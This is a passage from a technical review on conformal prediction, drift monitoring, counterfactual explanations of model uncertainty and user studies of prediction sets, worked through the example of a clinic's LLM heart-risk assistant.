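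$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working rate can't move far outside 0 to 1, because below 0 every set contains every answer and above 1 every set is empty. The average error rate after 5,000 patients is therefore within 1.8 points of 10%, however the data have changed. After 500 patients, the limit is 18 points, which is nearly useless.

This guarantee is an average over time, so it can still hold when a long period of high coverage offsets a long period of low coverage. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the size of the sets vary more from patient to patient. The method works better for a clinic that gets a test result the next day than for one that waits months for a diagnosis.

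### A monitoring routine

Before the clinic uses its threshold, it can check its software by repeatedly shuffling the labeled cases, calibrating on one part and testing on the rest, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. If the average coverage clearly differs from 90%, the software has a bug. But shuffling makes the cases exchangeable by construction, so this check can't reveal drift. To look for drift, the clinic should calibrate on its older cases and test on its newer ones.

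Once the assistant is in use, the routine has four parts.

1. For every patient, log the date, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the candidate answers with their scores, the threshold and the set the doctor saw. Add the groups the patient belongs to.
2. Choose patients for follow-up at random before anyone sees the output. Find out the correct answer for all of them, using the same labeling rule as in calibration.
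3. Count the misses in each batch of 115 followed-up patients, and raise an alarm at 18 or more.
4. Each week, compare the average set size, the share of empty sets, the scores and the mix of patients with those in the calibration set.

The batch size is close to a worked example in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook. A manager wants to notice if the share of defective products rises from 10% to 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise. The number of products to inspect is

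$$N \ge \left(\frac{0.3 \times 1.645 + 0.4 \times 1.282}{0.20 - 0.10}\right)^2 \approx 102$$

or 112 with a correction for the fact that defects come in whole numbers. Here 0.3 and 0.4 are the standard deviations for a single product at defect rates of 10% and 20%, and 1.645 and 1.282 are the points of the normal distribution that match the two accepted risks. For the clinic, a defect is a set without the correct answer. With 115 patients and an alarm at 18 misses, a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% triggers the alarm about 90% of the time. If coverage is still 90%, a false alarm occurs about 4% of the time. Smaller falls are much harder to detect, and noticing a fall to 85% with the same error rates takes about 380 patients.

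The 4% false alarm rate assumes that true coverage started at exactly 90%. If the threshold came from only 99 cases, random variation in the calibration sample raises the chance of an alarm to about 11%, even when nothing has changed since. Such an alarm is still useful because it tends to occur when the threshold was too low from the start. At 4% per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve batches is nearly 40%, so the clinic should confirm an alarm with a second batch unless the first was far over the limit.

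If a tenth of the patients have rare conditions, a batch of 115 will include only about 11 or 12 such patients, so the clinic needs a separate random sample from that group. But it shouldn't conclude too much from the group with the lowest observed coverage, because the result may be due to chance. If ten groups have 50 patients each and true coverage is 90% in all of them, the lowest observed coverage will be about 83% on average.

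The weekly comparison needs no correct answers, so it can give an early warning when the patients or prompts change. It can't detect when the model has become confidently wrong, because the sets would stay small and the scores would look normal.

Whenever the model version, the prompt instructions or the labeling rule changes, the clinic should recalibrate without waiting for an alarm. After a confirmed alarm, it should first look in the log for the cause. If only the mix of patients has changed, reweighting may be enough. Otherwise it needs a new calibration set from recent, randomly chosen patients, and until that is ready it should stop showing "90%" next to the answers.

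## Explaining uncertainty and putting error rates on explanations

When the assistant's answer set contains both "high risk" and "low risk", the doctor can see that the model is uncertain, but not which part of the description caused the uncertainty. A counterfactual search can find that part by looking for an edit that changes the model's certainty instead of its prediction. Other researchers do the reverse and apply conformal methods to explanations, so that an explanation comes with an error rate.

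### Finding what made the model unsure

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, ask for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a Bayesian neural network confident. The obvious approach is to change the input in whatever direction lowers the entropy fastest. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, that gives an image full of noise about which the network happens to be confident. Their method, CLUE, therefore adds a generator, a second network that turns a short code $z$ into a realistic input $g(z)$, and searches over codes:

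$$\min_z \; H\big(y \mid g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, $x_0$ is the original input and $\lambda$ sets the weight on distance. For the digit, the search returns a plausible digit with a corrected lower part, which suggests that the lower part caused the uncertainty.

In a user study, participants saw a case the network was unsure about next to a similar case it was confident about, and predicted whether the network would be confident about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the confident case. Accuracy was 62% both when other people had picked it and when it was picked at random, and 53% when it came from the fastest-direction approach. This is good evidence that the explanations carry information about the network's uncertainty. However, each version of the study had only ten participants,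 all graduate students in machine learning, and the two datasets had few features.

The generator is also the method's weak point. When Antorán and colleagues used a less capable one, the explanations highlighted details that the generator couldn't reproduce and that had nothing to do with the classifier's uncertainty. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, by Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, raises a broader objection to using a second model. That model learns what realistic data look like in place of the classifier, so an explanation can seem plausible even if the classifier hasn't learned this itself.

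Several changes to an input may each remove the model's uncertainty, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to return a varied set of these changes. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a search that first lowers epistemic uncertainty, which keeps the counterfactual realistic, and then lowers aleatoric uncertainty, which moves it away from cases where the categories overlap.

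### Shrinking a set from two labels to one

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Conformal Prediction Sets*, Maalej, Sönströd and Johansson (2025) look for the smallest change to an input that adds a label to its conformal set or removes one, at a fixed error rate. They tested this on tabular data, but the clinic can do a simple version by deleting details from a description.

Suppose the 58-year-old adds that the tightness also comes on after large meals, which could suggest a stomach problem. The clinic scores each verdict as one minus the fraction of 100 runs that return it, and calibration at a 10% error rate gave a threshold of 0.75. The prediction set therefore includes every verdict that appears in at least 25 runs.

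| Description | "High risk" | "Low risk" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark about meals | 60 | 40 | High risk or low risk |
| High cholesterol deleted | 55 | 45 | High risk or low risk |
| Remark about meals deleted | 80 | 20 | High risk |
| Smoking deleted | 15 | 85 | Low risk |

Deleting the remark about meals removes "low risk" from the set, and deleting the mention of smoking removes "high risk". The assistant's uncertainty comes from the conflict between these two details. The doctor should find out whether the man has a stomach problem, not ignore the remark just because the set is smaller without it.

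The result depends on the chosen error rate. At 5%, the threshold might rise to 0.85, and then deleting the remark would leave both labels in the set. The result also depends on chance. If the true rate of "low risk" answers after the deletion is 20%, a batch of 100 runs will contain 25 or more "low risk" answers about 13% of the time, so the clinic should repeat the comparison.

A more serious problem is that the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the edited description. The clinic picked it because its prediction set had a single label, so the description is not exchangeable with the calibration patients.

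*Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej, 2025) presents an alternative that doesn't require a search. It uses SHAP, an established method for dividing a model's output among its input features, to show how much each feature contributed to a label's p-value.

### A language model that explains its doubts

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method for language models, also called CLUE. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The method uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find pairs of passages that matter to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then uses the top three pairs to write an explanation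 of its uncertainty.

To test faithfulness, they insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and measure how much the entropy of the verdict changes. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changes the entropy more. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between mentions and entropy change was negative for all three models on both datasets, between −0.13 and −0.03. The best version of the new method raised it to between 0.02 and 0.10, but even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation.

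The human ratings are weak evidence for the new method. Twelve participants ranked three explanations of each claim, and two of the three explanations came from versions of the new method. Random ranking would therefore have put one of those two first 67% of the time. In the study, one of them came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness, which is only slightly better than chance.

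Sun and colleagues cover only uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence, so their method would suit the remark about meals, but not a patient with a disease the model knows little about.

### Keeping counterfactuals out of uncertain regions

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, start from the kind of counterfactual a bank might give a rejected applicant. The nearest input that flips the decision often lies just past the boundary, where the classifier is unreliable. They therefore accept a counterfactual $x'$ only if its conformal set contains the desired label $y^+$ and nothing else:

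$$\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x_0, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = \{y^+\}$$

Using one threshold for all cases causes the same problem as with the clinic's edited description, because the search selects for unusual points. CONFEX's practical version divides the possible inputs into small regions and calibrates a threshold in each. It treats any point too far from a region's calibration cases as uncertain.

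Nobody knows the true label of an invented applicant, so Bilkhoo and colleagues instead checked coverage on the nearest real test cases whose prediction sets contained only the desired label. The table shows results for house prices at a 90% target. Region width is given as a multiple of the typical distance between two houses. The last column shows how far the actual counterfactuals for the neural network were from the original.

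| Threshold | Coverage, neural network | Coverage, random forest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all cases | 71% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Regions of width 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Regions of width 0.10 | 94% | 95% | 0.12 |
| Regions of width 0.15 | 84% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Regions of width 0.20 | 69% | 57% | 0.07 |

Small regions solve the problem but require larger changes, and the clinic would have to choose the width well. At a width of 0.20, coverage for the neural network was no better than with a single threshold. The numbers are rough because they average only two repetitions. At 0.05, coverage over all test cases was about 100% too, which suggests that the method treated most of the space as uncertain.

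The formal guarantee is narrower than the method's purpose. For a new case from the same population that falls in a given region, the label set contains the true label 90% of the time, but sets with a single label may be right less often. Suppose 80% of the cases in a region get both labels and the other 20% get one label, which is wrong half the time. Coverage is still 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, yet the search uses only the single-label cases.

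The event compares a set with the true label, not an explanation with the classifier's behavior, so it doesn't concern faithfulness either. CONFEX does ensure that the counterfactual changes the classifier's decision, but it does this with an exact solver, not with conformal prediction. The solver needs the whole classifier written as linear constraints. The networks in the experiments had 50 hidden units, and Bilkhoo and colleagues expect difficulty with very large models.

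### A guarantee about the words in an explanation

The method in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Li and Huai, 2025) applies directly to language models and needs only their text output. It treats an explanation as the set of words in a medical question that matter to the answer. The model gives each word an importance score from 0 to 1, and the explanation consists of the words that score above a threshold. In the calibration questions, people have marked the words they consider essential. The loss is the fraction of those words missing from the explanation, so if people marked five and the explanation contains three of them, the loss is 0.4.

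The method picks the strictest threshold at which the average loss over $n$ calibration questions is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

If new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, the expected loss is then at most $\alpha$. This means that explanations contain, on average, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the words people would mark, although any single explanation may miss all of them.

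Li and Huai tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $\alpha$ = 0.45 and 0.8. The guarantee held, but it allowed explanations to miss, on average, up to 45% or 80% of the words that people had marked. The explanation for a question about a knee injury had six words, including four marked ones such as "twisting" and "tackled". The guarantee does not limit extra words, although the paper's conclusion describes it as doing so. An explanation that repeated the whole question would have a loss of zero because it would include every marked word.

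The guarantee concerns agreement with a human reference, not faithfulness. If the clinic's assistant relied on the referring doctor's name but gave high scores to "smokes" and "tightness", its explanations could still match the marked words perfectly. The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, so it is not evidence that they reflect what drove the answer.

*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) extends the approach to written reasoning. The method samples several responses and calibrates when to stop. With a chosen confidence over calibration sets, at least $1-\alpha$ of the time the response set contains at least one response with the correct final answer and reasoning that passes a separate validity check. In one test on visual math questions with $\alpha$ at 0.4, response sets averaged 2.76 responses, compared with 5.00 for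 an earlier method. The guarantee doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, and the method doesn't identify which response meets both conditions.

The same paper looks for training examples that are enough to preserve the guarantee. It estimates each example's contribution by comparing models trained with and without it, using shortcuts to avoid full retraining. Fine-tuning on the selected examples brought the correct answer into the set in 83% of trials for one model and 100% for another, while fine-tuning on random examples never did. This shows which examples are sufficient, but the original model may have learned the same thing from others. All the experiments used models that read images as well as text, and the paper leaves text-only models to future work.

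### Why the stronger guarantees don't carry over to text

The original CLUE, the counterfactuals for conformal sets and CONFEX were all developed on tables or small images. In a table, blood pressure can go from 150 to 149, and a solver can search the whole range. A sentence has no such scale, so we can't confirm that a search over text has found the smallest edit. CONFEX's regions are just as hard to define for prompts. Even with a good measure of similarity, each region would need enough calibration patients of its own.

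Repeated sampling adds computation. A classifier computes its probabilities in one step, while the clinic needs 100 runs to score one description. Calibrating on 99 patients therefore takes 9,900 requests, before any search for edits begins. Li and Huai's version for misspelled or reworded questions must find each word's highest score over all nearby wordings. If each of 20 words has three synonyms and up to two words may change, there are 1,771 wordings to check.

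The hardest obstacle is that calibration requires known correct answers, and nobody has a list of correct explanations. Indirect tests of faithfulness are an imperfect substitute because they rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

The clinic could partly achieve this by replacing the human marks in Li and Huai's method with measured effects, since their proof doesn't depend on where the marks come from. For each calibration patient, it would delete one detail at a time and mark those whose removal shifts the rate of "high risk" answers by at least 30 points. With five details per patient, there are six descriptions to run, including the original, so 100 runs of each for 99 patients would take 59,400 requests. The guarantee would then be that explanations name, on average,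 at least a chosen share of the details whose deletion shifts the rate that much.

That would guarantee faithfulness, but only for one kind of edit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful with respect to a stated family of changes if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for inputs changed in this way. A description with a detail neatly deleted might meet that requirement, but one full of underscores probably would not. Deleting one detail at a time would still miss overlapping details, such as smoking and nicotine patches.

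## Reporting the results to the person who must decide

A well-tested edit or a valid error rate is useful to the clinic only if it helps the doctor decide better. Experiments on this question usually show a model's output to different groups in different forms and compare how often each group is right. Most participants are paid online volunteers, and most experiments on prediction sets use photographs, so the results are only indirect evidence about a doctor reading a language model's answers.

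### Prediction sets as decision aids

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people and an analysis plan published in advance. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set had the same coverage, but the conformal sets were smaller on average and grew when the model was less certain.

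People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations over people without help and by 0.4 to 0.7 over people given three answers. The sets saved a significant amount of time only on the task with names. The models were classifiers with 10 or 20 possible answers, so the tasks did not test language models that write their own answers.

Even with this gain, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time on the emotion task, while the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. They also did worse than the model on the task with names. One likely reason is that the researchers didn't show them which answer in a set the model preferred. The clinic can avoid this by showing how many of 100 runs gave each verdict.

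In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. On hard photographs, people with conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels, but only 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. Reading through 50 labels is tiring, though the drop may be partly because photographs with large sets are harder to begin with.

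The researchers also distorted some photographs with blur, snow or frost, so that they no longer resembled the calibration data. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Photographs | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, 30 labels per set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard and distorted, 91 labels per set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

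In the bottom row, the model was nearly always wrong but people often recognized the object. Seeing the top answer or the top ten answers misled them, and they did no better with the sets than without help. On easy distorted photographs, sets did worse than the top answer alone, at 79.5% against 89.6%. Sets therefore helped most when the model's first choice was wrong and people couldn't do well by themselves. Even then, the benefit depended on the sets still containing the correct label for about 90% of the hard distorted photographs, which no guarantee covered.

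### Whether people may leave the set

A clinic could let its doctors overrule a prediction set or require them to choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two policies using 194,407 answers that 2,751 people gave about noisy photographs. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose outside it, at every error rate worth considering.

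The strict policy has a cost, because it forces a person into a mistake whenever the set lacks the correct answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose that narrowing a set never makes a person miss a correct answer that is still in it. Then

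$$\text{harm} = P(\text{the person is right alone and the set lacks the correct answer})$$

Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients by herself. The sets lack the correct cause for 10 patients, including 6 she would have got right. If the sets help her with 11 others, her total rises to 85, but 6 patients are worse off. Before anyone uses the system, the clinic can estimate how many patients it would harm from past diagnoses that doctors made without help. But the clinic can't verify the assumption, because nobody can observe the same doctor making the same decision both with and without the set.

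In the photograph data, every system that ruled out any answers did some harm. Capping harm at 1% of cases excluded the most accurate systems.

The strict policy seems wrong for the clinic, because a doctor examines the patient and may know things that the description leaves out, whereas participants in these experiments saw the same picture as the classifier. Straitouri and colleagues cite some evidence from clinicians. In a study of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions, doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a conformal set is underdefined. A set doesn't give the probability of each of its answers, which a doctor needs to weigh a missed heart condition against an unnecessary test.

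### What people infer from a language model's answer

Most users see fluent text without a prediction set. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o gave for their answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. They generally overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. GPT-4's explanations likewise raised the confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers much more than their accuracy.

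The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the models' levels of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a typical mix of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these.

Opening explanations with wording that matched the model's internal confidence partly solved this problem. People's estimates came closer to the model's, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording depended on token probabilities, so a clinic with text-only access would have to use agreement between repeated answers instead.

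A newer experiment suggests that the way uncertainty is displayed matters too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

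Highlighting words increased how often people agreed with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose for wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as well as for right ones (from 83% to 89%). A drawback of showing scores for each step was that people searched the web for fewer questions (25%, compared with 34% without scores) and clicked fewer links. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

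These results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how they estimated uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as true to how such systems work, and it hardly matters to a clinic choosing between complete displays. The scores were probably overconfident, which would limit how much any display could help. Other experiments have been more encouraging. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve users' accuracy as well as their trust. Phrasing may also matter, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite a finding that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

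### Reliance without better decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on tabular cases. GPT-4o predicted whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass, and was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Each of 320 participants judged 20 cases, seeing the prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

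The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they made people follow the model slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong (p = 0.03). The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made wrong predictions harder to spot, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, which gave them a chance to correct misplaced trust. A doctor may wait months for the outcome, so overreliance could last longer in a clinic.

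Less is known about how counterfactual explanations affect reliance. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and others in which language models turned the output of older explanation methods into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the counterfactual explanations alone in 90% of cases. Stories based on SHAP improved people's understanding of the model but didn't change how often they agreed with it. The user study of the original CLUE method tested whether people could predict a classifier's confidence. It didn't test whether they made better decisions. An edit with measured counts is more trustworthy than a persuasive paragraph, but we don't know whether doctors would treat it differently.

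The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. It suggests that a medical model present the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This is sensible, but each piece of evidence would still need checking because a model can invent arguments on both sides.

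### What the law asks for

In the European Union, the patient may also have a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, which Goethals and colleagues quote, covers decisions that a deployer, meaning the organization using the system, bases on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision.

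Goethals and colleagues presume that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced that output for that person. This reading is reasonable, but it comes from machine learning researchers, not a court. The clinic would need legal advice on whether its assistant counts as high-risk, when the duty starts to apply, and what data protection law requires separately.

| Tool | What it could contribute | What it leaves out |
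|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | How often the verdict changes when a stated detail of the patient's description changes | How the doctor used the verdict, and whether the detail matters medically |
| Bayesian methods | How far the verdict depends on what the model has not learned, if the clinic has the weights | Which details led to the verdict |
| Conformal prediction | How often answer sets contain the correct answer in a named population | Which details led to the verdict, and the chance of an error for this patient |

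A tested edit comes closest to what the article describes, and the assistant's own paragraph of reasons would be a poor substitute. The clinic could tell the patient that the assistant usually answered "high risk" to his description, but usually "low risk" when the description was changed to say he had quit smoking ten years ago. The clinic should add that this does not predict what quitting would do for him.

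None of the tools can supply the main elements of the doctor's decision. If she orders a stress test because of the man's symptoms and gives the verdict little weight, only she can explain that. She should record her reasons when she makes the decision, including whether she would have ordered the test without the assistant.

### A report for the doctor

The clinic could ask the assistant to write up the results for the doctor, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can distort an accurate explanation when they put it into words. A fixed template that software fills with the measured numbers avoids this. For the 58-year-old, it might read:

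> The assistant's verdict is "high risk". It gave this answer in 80 of 100 runs of the original description, and in 36 of 100 runs when we changed "smokes" to "quit ten years ago". Edits we did not test may matter as much. The 80 in 100 measures how consistently the assistant repeats its answer, so it can't reveal a mistake that the assistant makes every time. We counted text answers and had no access to the model's weights. At a chosen error rate of 10%, this patient's answer set contains only "high risk". We calibrated on 99 patients from routine check-ups between March and August, and we expect about 90% of sets for similar patients to contain the correct risk level. We have since followed up 70 randomly chosen patients whose set contained only "high risk", and 62 of them were at high risk. None of this shows how the model reached its verdict, whether its reasons are medically sound, or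 the probability that this man has heart disease.

The follow-up count is the most useful number for the doctor because it covers patients who got the same output as this one. It is still an average over those patients, and with only 70 of them, the true share could easily be between about 79% and 94%.

A misleading version is shorter and easier to read:

> The patient is at high risk. There is a 90% chance this answer is right, and the assistant is 80% confident. Smoking is the main cause, so quitting would make the patient low risk.

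The 90% is an average over patients, not the probability that the verdict for this man is correct. Even specialists can easily confuse the two. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says of a 95% set containing diseases B and D that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability". This is wrong if read as a statement about one patient, because the 95% is also an average over patients.

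The 80% measures how often the assistant behaves this way, but calling it confidence suggests that the assistant is right 80% of the time when it gives such an answer. The last sentence presents a fact about the prompt as medical advice, and the clinic tested a description of a man who quit ten years ago, not one who quits today.

The careful version takes longer to read, and the experiments above don't establish that it leads to better decisions. The clinic could test this by having its doctors judge past cases with known outcomes, showing them the report for a random half and only the verdict for the rest. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 judgments in each half, and more if a few doctors make most of them. The clinic should also count how often doctors follow wrong verdicts. If the report makes them follow every verdict more often, average accuracy could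 rise even though they catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes.
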